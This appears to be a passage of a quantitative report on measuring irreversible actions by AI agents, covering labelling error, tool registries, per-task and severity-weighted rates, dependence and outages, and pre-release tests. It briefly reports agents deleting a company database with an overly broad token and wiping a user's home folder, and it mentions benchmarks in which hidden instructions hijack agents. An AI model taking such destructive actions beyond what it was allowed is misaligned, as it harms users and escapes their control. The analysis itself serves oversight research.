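The risk scores show that irreversible actions are often trivial. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, but calls that sent them automatically had an average risk of 1.7, where 1 means that a mistake would have no bad consequences. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records and displayed them to users averaged 4.4, even though they changed nothing in the database.

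### From a share of calls to a count

The simplest way to use the figure is to multiply it by the number of tool calls a company's own agents make. A company whose agents make 50,000 calls a month would expect 400 irreversible actions in that month. This works only if those calls resemble the average call in Anthropic's sample, which will be true of few deployments.

Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding agents make many calls per task because they read and edit files repeatedly. Anthropic sampled calls rather than deployments, so these agents count for more in the sample than agents that finish their work in a few steps.

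| Deployment | Calls in a month | Irreversible calls | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Sales agent that emails customers | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both together | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

In a random sample of these calls, about 0.3% would be irreversible, which is neither agent's actual share. Nearly all of the sample would come from the coding agent, although the sales agent takes two thirds of the irreversible actions.

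Because the sample consists of separate calls, the study also can't say how often a session includes an irreversible action. If every session had 50 calls and each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of sessions would include at least one:

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$$

Irreversible calls are more likely to come in clusters, as when an agent works through a mailing list. If each session with any irreversible calls had ten of them, only 4% of sessions would include one, and the overall rate would still be 0.8%. A manager deciding which sessions to review would need to know how clustered the calls are.

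A count of calls can also exceed the number of effects. For example, an agent that sends an email on its third attempt, after two failures, has made three calls for one effect.

The sample covers only one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently. It is also about a year old. Anthropic expected agents to spread from software engineering into fields where mistakes have more serious consequences, which could raise the share of irreversible actions even if the agents did not change.

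### How labelling errors change the result

Even a very accurate labeller can badly misjudge a rare category. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the fraction of irreversible calls that it flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the fraction of all other calls that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true irreversible share is $p$, the measured share $m$ is

$$m = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

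The first term is the irreversible calls that the labeller catches, and the second is its false alarms.

If the true share of irreversible calls is 0.8%, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce a measured share of 1.7%, more than twice the true one. In a million calls, it would correctly flag 7,200 of the 8,000 irreversible ones and wrongly flag 9,920, or 1%, of the 992,000 others. Of the 17,120 flagged calls, 58% would be false alarms. They outnumber the real cases because the 1% error rate applies to 124 other calls for every irreversible one.

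Claude, which labelled the calls for Anthropic, flagged only 0.8% of them as irreversible. A labeller with 99% specificity would flag 1% even if none were irreversible. Assuming the published figure is the raw share of flagged calls, Claude's specificity was at least about 99.2%.

That still leaves a wide range for the true share. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1},$$

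and the table applies it to a measured share of 0.8%. The sensitivities and specificities are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Irreversible calls in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.78% | 7,800 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.34% | 3,300 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.40% | 14,000 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.61% | 6,100 |

The highest estimate is about four times the lowest. Sampling error is small by comparison. In a sample this large, it would typically move a share of 0.8% by less than 0.02 percentage points either way.

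Someone allowed to read the calls could narrow the range quickly. Of 200 flagged calls, about 175 would be irreversible if the first row were true, but only about 75 if the second were. The reader would also have to check some unflagged calls to find irreversible ones that Claude missed. A thousand unflagged calls would contain about seven missed cases if the third row were true, and probably one or none if the first were.

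Anthropic could not do this with its customers' calls, so it validated the labels on internal data where possible. Claude may label customers' traffic more or less accurately than it labels Anthropic's own. A company that counts its own agents' actions doesn't have this problem, because it can read its own logs.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) gives some idea of the errors to expect. It describes the weaknesses of Anthropic Insights, the tool the company's teams use to study conversations without reading them. When a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Descriptions of groups of conversations also tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions behind them encourage Claude to point it out. To measure how common something is, the appendix recommends fixed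 categories, with an option such as "nothing notable" when a question might not apply. The February study gave Claude a way to decline, which should have reduced false alarms.

In an earlier validation of the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their group. That test covered the topics of conversations, so it doesn't give an error rate for irreversibility. But a 3% error rate would matter little for software engineering, which accounts for half of all calls, and would make the count unusable for a category that accounts for only 0.8%.

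Repeating the study with the same labeller would still be informative, because a constant error rate would affect both results similarly. Changing the labeller could create a false trend. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.5% while agents behaved as before, the measured share would rise from 0.8% to 1.2%.

### Newer figures that measure something else

Anthropic has since released more usage data, but without a new figure for the share of actions that are irreversible. For Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. One of the groups, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of the conversations it studied.

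The 0.8% and the Stanford group's figure of more than 50% measure different things, so they don't show a jump in the irreversible share. The Stanford group counted work as consequential if it affected other people or was hard to undo, so much of it may be easy to reverse. It also counted whole conversations with the Claude chatbot, where the typical case was someone seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. If that person then signs a contract, the person has taken the irreversible action, and Claude may not have called any tools.

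Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reports that agents make more than five million tool calls every working day through its official server for connecting agents to its products. Nearly a third of these calls are writes, which create or change something, such as a work item or its status.

Many of these writes are easy to undo, since a person can change a status back. Others may trigger notifications that colleagues act on before anyone notices a mistake. The share of writes is best treated as a rough ceiling on the share of irreversible calls, because reading can also cause lasting harm if it leads to a disclosure. Applying Anthropic's figure of 0.8% to Atlassian's volume would give 40,000 irreversible calls a day, but no evidence shows that the figure holds for Atlassian's users, 44% of whom are not on software teams.

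### What 177,000 tools can show

Researchers can also study agents through the tools that developers publish for them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Stein found the servers on GitHub and in a registry called Smithery. The servers date from November 2024, when Anthropic released the protocol, to February 2026.

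Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three classes by their direct impact. Perception tools, such as web search, access and read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse data or help an agent plan. Action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81% of the time.

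Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

The 65% is a share of downloads, which don't show how often agents use a tool to change the outside world. Someone who installs a tool may never use it. A programmer who sets up the same server on ten virtual machines can add ten downloads, while an office that installed it once and has used it daily since adds one. Download counts also leave out remote servers, which users don't install, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies use routinely.

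The calculation also treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has four perception tools and six action tools, each download adds four uses of perception tools and six of action tools, even if the agent only reads. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, which held about a quarter of the tools.

Another weakness of the trend is that Stein recorded the tools on older servers only once, in October 2025. If a server from late 2024 added its action tools the following summer, Stein counts them as if they had been there from the start. The rise therefore shows that people turned to servers with more action tools, but does not capture any growth in action tools on the servers they already used.

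Even a perfect record of calls to action tools would not show what share are irreversible, because the category is far broader than irreversible actions. It includes logging in to a website and running code in a sandbox, both of which may leave nothing to undo. Stein suggests that future work could sort actions by reversibility.

Payment tools are a partial exception, because some payments are among the hardest actions to reverse. The number of public servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly matched the growth in published tools of all kinds, which increased about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,000.

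The size of such a collection also depends on where researchers look. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) gathered 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers in May 2026, nearly four times as many tools as Stein had three months earlier. Some of these were new, but Cohere had also searched seven directories, while Stein had left out servers that no GitHub user had starred. Cohere describes its data as a measure of supply, meaning what developers have built rather than what anyone uses. Only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a complete task from the US government's database of occupations. Neither collection includes the private tools that companies build for their own systems, though agents may do much of their most consequential work with them.

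Tool lists are likely to become less informative about irreversible actions as general-purpose tools spread. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but a tool for clicking on web pages looks the same in the data whether an agent uses it to check a train timetable or to buy a non-refundable ticket.

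## Does the count show how deeply an agent is integrated?

Even an error-free count of a company's agents' irreversible actions would show how deeply the agents are integrated only if those with higher counts were also harder to do without. No published study appears to have tested whether they are, so the case for the measure relies on argument.

### The case for the count

An agent can't email customers or pay suppliers until someone gives it an account and the necessary permissions. A company is unlikely to do this for an agent it is only trying out, so regular irreversible actions suggest that the agent has moved beyond a trial.

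Irreversible actions also tend to involve outsiders. A customer who receives a delivery date from the agent plans around it, and a supplier who receives an order buys materials. Removing the agent then affects people who never chose to use it.

The effects of irreversible actions also accumulate. An agent's weekly users can fall to zero when a company loses interest, but the emails it sent and the payments it made remain. They are easy to count because banks and mail servers already keep records, while finding out how much staff rely on an agent takes interviews or experiments.

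These arguments are much stronger for tracking a single deployment over time than for comparing different deployments. If an agent only drafted emails in January but sends 300 a week by itself in June, the company has probably come to rely on it more.

### A mailing agent and a hospital agent

Suppose a retailer's agent sends a newsletter once a quarter. It reads the customer list, writes the text, checks the links, and emails 10,000 customers with a single call. The job takes 20 calls in total. The delivered emails count as irreversible here, although people who classify actions disagree about this. If the agent disappeared, an employee could send the next newsletter in an afternoon.

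A hospital's agent makes 2,000 edits a day to the appointment schedule. Staff can reverse any edit until the appointment takes place. But the hospital has reassigned the clerks who used to do this work, and none of the remaining staff know the rules for matching patients to clinics.

Over a 90-day quarter, the mailing agent makes one irreversible call, or 10,000 if each email counts separately. Its irreversible share is 1/20, or 5%. The hospital agent makes 180,000 edits, none of them irreversible, so its count and share are both zero. The mailing agent ranks higher on both measures, though the hospital depends far more on its agent.

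Someone defending the count could fairly object that the hospital's edits are less reversible than they look, since a patient may already have taken a day off work for an appointment that the agent then moved. A stricter reviewer would give the hospital a higher count for this reason. But the hospital depends on the agent because it reassigned the clerks, and it would depend on the agent just as much if every edit were reversible. If the hospital had kept the clerks practiced at the work, it would depend on the agent much less, and the count would still be zero.

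### Reading more files lowers the share

The share can also change when neither the irreversible actions nor the company's dependence has changed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls in a month, eight of them irreversible, so its share is 0.8%. The company then switches to a new model that reads more files before it acts. The agent now makes 3,000 calls to do the same work, including the same eight irreversible ones:

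$$\frac{8}{1{,}000} = 0.8\% \qquad \frac{8}{3{,}000} \approx 0.27\%$$

The share of irreversible actions has fallen by two thirds, but customers have received the same emails. A model that read several files with each call could raise the share just as easily.

Models differ in whether they take more actions on harder tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. On one of them, a set of general assistant tasks, Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions when the tasks were harder. The share of an agent's actions that are irreversible could therefore fall simply because its users gave it harder work.

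The underlying problem is what the count is divided by. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts for self-driving cars can't be read as estimates of risk without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Tool calls are a poor measure of exposure for irreversible actions, because in most calls the agent had no opportunity to take one.

### Batches and chains

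Both numbers also depend on how the software groups its work. The table shows three ways for the mailing agent to send the same 10,000 emails, with the same 19 preparatory calls.

| Method | Irreversible calls | All calls | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for all customers | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 calls for 100 customers each | 100 | 119 | 84% |
| One call per customer | 10,000 | 10,019 | 99.8% |

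A company could lower its count of irreversible actions by sending emails in larger batches. Splitting harmless work into more calls, such as reading a long file page by page, lowers the share of calls that are irreversible.

Counting records in incident databases has a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection that records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had, and warns that equal numbers of records don't necessarily mean equal numbers of people affected.

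A series of reversible actions can also cause a permanent loss. Suppose an agent shortens the time a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one, a change anyone can undo. It then deletes an old table, which an administrator can restore from yesterday's backup. Two days later that backup has expired and the table can't be recovered. A reviewer who judged each action as the agent took it would have counted no irreversible actions.

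Software can catch some chains by looking at the whole session. The disclosure rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested checks whether the agent has already read any data, but it would miss the expired backup. Kang and colleagues built a program that adds up the losses from undoing a sequence of calls. The total matters for compensable actions, because six flight changes at $50 each cost $300, which may be too much even if each fee is acceptable.

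### Counting per task or per customer

The simplest repair is to divide by something other than tool calls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends that analysts state who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For agents, two candidates are

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{irreversible calls}}{\text{tasks completed}} \qquad r_{\text{customer}} = \frac{\text{irreversible effects}}{\text{customers served}}$$

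A rate per task solves the dilution problem. If the agent with eight irreversible calls completes 200 tasks a month, its rate is 0.04 per task with either model. A rate per customer solves the batching problem, because each customer receives one newsletter no matter how the software groups them.

Good denominators are not always available. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses official records of miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes it estimates use from the popularity of the software on GitHub. A company knows how many customers it has, but a "task" is less clearly defined. If an agent split one request into five tasks and took the same actions, its rate of irreversible actions per task would fall to a fifth.

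The mailing agent still ranks above the hospital agent when irreversible actions are counted per task or per customer. It makes one irreversible call per task and sends one irreversible email per customer, while the hospital agent's rates are both zero.

### Weighting by severity and people affected

A weighted count gives each irreversible action $i$ a severity $s_i$ and multiplies it by the number of people affected, $n_i$:

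$$W = \sum_i s_i n_i$$

Rabanser and colleagues use severity weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If an unwanted newsletter has low severity, the mailing agent scores $0.25 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}500$, whether it sends the newsletters in one batch or many. The hospital agent still scores zero because it has no counted actions to weight.

The sum can also rank trivial harms above serious ones. An email that discloses one patient's medical record would score 1, far below the newsletter, and no choice of weights to correct this is obviously right.

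Rabanser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring severity separately from frequency. They have an AI model judge whether an agent broke any of a list of rules during a task, such as verifying a customer's identity or charging the correct amount. Let $P$ be the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule, and $H$ the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks. Their safety score is

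$$\text{safety} = 1 - P \times H.$$

Suppose one agent breaks a minor rule in 20% of its tasks and another breaks a serious rule in 5%. Their scores are equal:

$$1 - 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.95 \qquad 1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.95$$

Rabanser and colleagues also report the score's two parts separately, because the score alone would not show the difference. They leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. On a customer service benchmark, the newest models broke rules less often than older ones. Across all models, wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind of violation, and severe violations were rare.

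Their score covers broken rules, and an agent can take an irreversible action without breaking any, such as signing a contract its manager wanted. But a company could separate a count in the same way, by reporting how many irreversible actions its agent takes per task, how severe they are on average, and what the worst ones were. The mailing agent would have one per task, with a severity of 0.25. The hospital agent would have none and so no average severity, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone judge how much the hospital relies on it.

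### Counting effects that nobody can undo any more

Another repair counts effects when their undo window closes, whether or not they were reversible at the start. If action $i$ happens at time $t_i$ and people can reverse it for a period $u_i$, the stock of closed effects at time $t$ is

$$K(t) = \text{number of unreversed effects with } t_i + u_i \le t.$$

The mailing agent's undo window is zero, so each newsletter adds 10,000 to the stock. Suppose every hospital edit concerns an appointment 14 days later, and staff reverse none of the edits. After 90 days, the appointments from the first 76 days of edits have taken place, so the stock is $2{,}000 \times 76 = 152{,}000$.

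| Measure over 90 days | Mailing agent | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls | 1 | 0 |
| Irreversible share | 5% | 0% |
| Irreversible calls per task | 1 | 0 |
| Irreversible effects per customer or patient | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted by severity and people | 2,500 | 0 |
| Effects past their undo window | 10,000 | 152,000 |

The stock is the only measure in the table that ranks the hospital agent higher, but that is because the hospital agent is busier. An agent that changed the colour of 2,000 calendar entries a day, with the same 14-day window, would have the same stock, though nobody would miss it if it were switched off. The stock would also be no lower if the hospital had kept its clerks.

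The stock is still useful because it includes chains like the one with the expired backup and shows how much of an agent's past work people could no longer reverse if they found a fault today.

### Permissions, code and approval

Other evidence of integration, such as a list of the agent's permissions, doesn't require counting actions. Stein argues that tools define what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how people configure it. Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio for each task based on the tools available, so a developer knows the ratio before the agent starts, and it doesn't change if the agent reads extra files.

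A list of an agent's permissions shows what it could do, even if it never does it. Such a list could have exposed the overly broad token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database, but it would not have shown whether anyone relied on the agent.

Researchers can also score autonomy from an agent's code without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher.

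| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on interactions between agents |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

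Many of these ratings come from settings in the code. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent always asks a person for input, never asks, or asks only when deciding whether to stop. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications, giving eight the highest rating for actions and seven the highest rating for working without human input.

The researchers agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, but the kappa for the actions attribute was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for anyone interested in irreversible actions, because this attribute is the one most closely related to them.

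A code score also can't reflect changes in the people around the agent. The hospital agent's code could be the same on its first day as on the day the last trained clerk leaves. Cihon and colleagues themselves warn that code inspection misses how an agent's actions change its surroundings over time.

Human approval is more informative about trust than the count is. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the tool more or because it needed less help.

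People can depend on an agent even if they don't trust it and supervise it closely. A hospital clerk who approved all 2,000 of an agent's schedule edits in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. The records would list a person's approval for every edit, but the clerk might be unable to build the schedule alone.

### Working without the agent

The most direct way to measure dependence is to take the agent away and see how much longer the work takes. Suppose a trained clerk needs three minutes to make one of the hospital's edits. Replacing the hospital's agent would take 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 clerks, whom the hospital would first have to train. Replacing the mailing agent would take one employee an afternoon each quarter. This measure correctly ranks the hospital's agent far above the mailing agent.

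Data on how people work without AI is harder to collect than a count of irreversible actions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 57 experienced software developers to work on tasks of their own choosing, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were assigned to be done without AI.

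Because of these choices, METR considers its estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low. Developers withheld the tasks where they depended most on AI. Their reluctance to work without AI is a sign of integration, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who dislike working without AI may still be able to do it.

Hours of use are easier to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure doesn't show what would happen if they stopped using it.

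Medical researchers have run cleaner tests with a simpler kind of AI. The tool marks possible polyps (growths that can become cancerous) on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It isn't an agent and changes nothing outside the screen, so its count of irreversible actions would always be zero.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of procedures before they had the tool, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after did not differ significantly. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed. Three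 of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill in that group.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests the opposite. After four centres began using AI routinely, the rate at which 19 experienced doctors detected adenomas, a type of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Whichever result is closer to the truth, a count of irreversible actions could not have shown whether a hospital's doctors had lost skill.

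Outages can test how deeply an agent is integrated without anyone having to plan an experiment. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults at the same time, and Anthropic took nearly three hours to fix its own. KIberblick's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) notes that people working with coding agents could not switch to the obvious alternatives. Such days seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the internet-testing company Ookla analysed user complaints about four AI apps and found six days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Growing use may explain part of the rise, because Ookla compared each day's complaints with the app's median for the whole period.

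To learn from an outage, an organisation has to record what happens to its work. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* studies the failure of the electronic record system at Swedish hospitals in November 2017. Staff had already been rating their workload from 1 to 6 five times a day. The study compares those ratings, the number of patients per bed and the length of stays during the breakdown with those on days when the system worked. The hospital with the scheduling agent could make the same comparison. A three-hour outage would still understate its dependence on the agent, because staff can postpone bookings for an afternoon but not for a month.

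Organisations can also assess dependence before anything fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms rate each AI system on how critical it is to a service and how easily they could replace it. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another in acceptable time, degradable if the service could fall back on something like manual work, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback. By these definitions, the hospital agent is critical and irreducible, so it belongs in the highest of four tiers, while the mailing agent belongs in the lowest.

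Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the firm no longer has the staff or skills to use it. In one example, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre that could take over. If managers shrink the call centre, the firm depends more on the assistant, even though the assistant does the same work as before. Shelby's ratings rely on judgement, and Shelby leaves it to future work to develop a numerical score for the time and effort of replacing a system.

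### The part of integration that the count can capture

Integration depth includes dependence on the agent and dependence on what it has done. A count of irreversible actions can't capture dependence on the agent, which consists of lost skills and missing fallbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. Their decision to delegate has become hard to reverse, which can happen even if every action the system takes is reversible.

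The count can capture some of a company's dependence on what its agent has done, mainly commitments to outsiders. Suppose a purchasing agent signed 30 binding supply contracts in a year, and 18 have since ended. Staff have full records of seven of the 12 still running, but the delivery terms of the other five are only in the agent's files. If the company removed the agent, it would still have to manage all 12 contracts and would have serious trouble with the five whose terms staff don't have.

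The irreversible count of 30 gives the company a list to check, but someone still has to find the 12 and then the five. The list may also be incomplete. A contract that the company can cancel for a small fee is compensable, so the count excludes it, but somebody has to manage the deliveries until the company cancels.

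## What do tests before release already measure?

Before release, a developer can list an agent's tools and test the agent. Both produce numbers that resemble the share of its actions that are irreversible. But a tool list doesn't show how often the agent will use each tool, and most published safety tests deliberately put models in difficult situations.

### A ratio calculated from the tool list

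Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task $T$ as the fraction of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{read-only tools} + \text{reversible tools}}{\text{all tools available for } T}$$

The ratio is 1 if the agent can exactly undo the effects of every tool it has, and 0 if every tool is compensable or irreversible. The formula treats these two classes the same, so the disagreement over which one emails belong to doesn't affect the result.

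Waghmare and Sufi maintain a registry of 536 real tools from 20 servers, with the labels needed to calculate the ratio.

| Class | Tools | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

If R0 tools count as read-only and R1 tools as reversible, the ratio is

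$$\rho = \frac{333 + 31}{536} = \frac{364}{536} \approx 0.68.$$

This figure depends on draft labels. When Sufi reviewed the 31 restorable tools, only one stayed in R1. Moving the other 30 into higher classes would lower the ratio to 334/536, or 62%. Zhai and colleagues would count all 39 R3 tools as reversible if an administrator could exactly undo their effects, which would raise the ratio to 403/536, or 75%.

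The 68% describes the registry rather than any particular deployment, because no agent is likely to use all 536 tools. The ratio is 1 for an agent that can only search documents and 0 for one that can only issue refunds and send messages.

Developers can also change the ratio without changing what the agent can do. Suppose an agent has three reading tools and one that sends email, so its ratio is 3/4. If the developer splits one of the reading tools into five narrower ones, the agent has seven reading tools out of eight, and its ratio rises to 7/8 even though it can still send the same emails.

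### Why the ratio doesn't limit the number of costly actions

Zhai and colleagues also draw a prediction from the ratio. In a run of $n$ actions, they write, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least

$$(1 - \rho(T)) \cdot n.$$

This implies that the agent with three reading tools and one email tool takes at least 25 costly actions in every 100, but it takes only two if it reads 98 documents and sends two emails.

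The prediction leaves out how often the agent calls each tool. If $q_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, the expected number of calls to costly tools is

$$n \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{costly tools}} q_i.$$

When the agent calls all its tools equally often, this equals $(1 - \rho)n$ exactly. When it calls the costly tools less often than the others, the true number is lower and the bound fails. This is probably the case for most agents, since they tend to read many things before they change one. For the whole registry, the bound would predict at least 321 costly actions in 1,000 calls. Anthropic's estimate for deployed agents was far lower, at eight irreversible calls in 1,000, though that figure leaves out compensable actions and comes from different tools.

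General-purpose tools cause a further problem. Suppose a coding agent's only tool is a shell, which runs any command. Because a shell can permanently delete files, a cautious reviewer would class it as irreversible, which makes the ratio 0. The bound then predicts that all of the agent's calls are irreversible, even if 990 out of 1,000 only list or read files. The bound fails even when the agent uses all its tools equally often, because the same tool makes both harmless and harmful calls.

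The bound also includes corrections that may never be needed, since a compensable action needs correcting only if it conflicts with a new instruction. For example, an email with the correct date needs no correction unless someone changes the date.

The researchers gave agents simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps in event planning, travel and publishing. They switched tools on or off to set the ratio at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, then interrupted with instructions that contradicted the agent's first compensable action. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, their recovery method matched the quality of starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. Because the researchers created the conflicts deliberately, the experiments measure how well an agent recovers from a conflict but not how often conflicts occur.

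The ratio is still a quick warning about what an agent is equipped to do. A company could reasonably ask why an agent that only answers questions about timetables has a ratio of 0.5. To predict how many irreversible actions the agent will take, the company would need records of the agent at work.

### Replaying 2,158 benchmark runs

Benchmarks provide such records before release. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two of them, AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and tau-squared-bench, which tests agents in conversation with a simulated user. Without rerunning the model, they went through the recorded calls and noted where their gate, a program that asks a person to approve calls in R2 or above, would have stopped the agent.

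In 1,209 of the runs, nobody was attacking the agent. These runs contained 8,761 tool calls, and the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times:

$$\frac{1{,}904}{8{,}761} \approx 22\%$$

That is about 1.6 requests per run. Only 119 of the harmless runs both completed their task and would have needed no approval. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them, which can make an edit reversible, removed only one of the 1,904 requests because few of the calls were file edits that qualified.

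The 22% covers a broader set of actions than the figure in Anthropic's study of deployed agents, so it doesn't show that benchmark agents act irreversibly 27 times as often. The gate flags compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones, and it treats many web requests as possible disclosures. Anthropic's figure covers only calls that a model classified as irreversible in context.

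The results depend on the choice of gate. A gate that applied only to high-severity actions would have stopped 1,087 of the same 8,761 calls, or 12%, and missed 20 of the 29 attack actions that the stricter gate caught.

The harmless benchmark runs were also short, averaging about seven calls each, whereas the coding agents common in Anthropic's sample make many calls per task. If the benchmark agents had needed the same 1.6 approvals in runs of 50 calls, the share of calls needing approval would have been about 3%. A real refusal would also have changed what the agent did next, but the replay keeps counting the recorded calls.

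A fair comparison would apply the same rules to benchmark runs and deployment logs. Even then, the share of irreversible actions in the benchmark would match the share in deployment only if the two had a similar mix of tasks.

### Finishing a task without overwriting someone's work

AI companies also test directly for harmful actions. OpenAI's test for accidental data destruction resembles the case of a colleague who edits a file while an agent is working on it. The testers plant a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace where the agent is likely to overwrite them. The agent must complete its task and leave the user's work intact.

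OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each model. One measures only whether the model avoided overwriting the user's work, and the other also requires a correct result. Terra and Luna are smaller versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
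| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score matters because an agent that did nothing would never overwrite anything, so it would score 1.00 on avoidance but 0 on the combined score. If the scores are shares of attempts, GPT-5.5 left the user's work alone in 88% of them but finished the task correctly in only half of those. Sol overwrote something in 17% of attempts, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but was just as likely to finish the task correctly without overwriting anything.

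It is difficult to tell whether OpenAI's models improved between the 2025 models and Sol, because their instructions also changed. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without needing such prompts, so that they could work more independently. A small drop in the score might therefore mean that Sol is more careless, or that it is nearly as careful with less help.

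The test measures respect for other people's work, which is related to irreversibility but not the same. A model fails if it overwrites the user's edits, even when they are in version control and a command can restore them, but it passes if it permanently deletes a file at the user's request.

The test also covers only data loss from conflicts with a user's edits. OpenAI published these scores on 9 July 2026, the day before Sol deleted most of Matt Shumer's home folder. That deletion came from a mishandled system setting, so even a perfect score would not have been good evidence that Sol would handle the setting correctly.

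### Asking before paying or sending

Another test checks whether a model operating a computer asks the user before it takes a consequential step. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to stop and ask. OpenAI sets some of the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the models can add their own.

The scores in OpenAI's card go back to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

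| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
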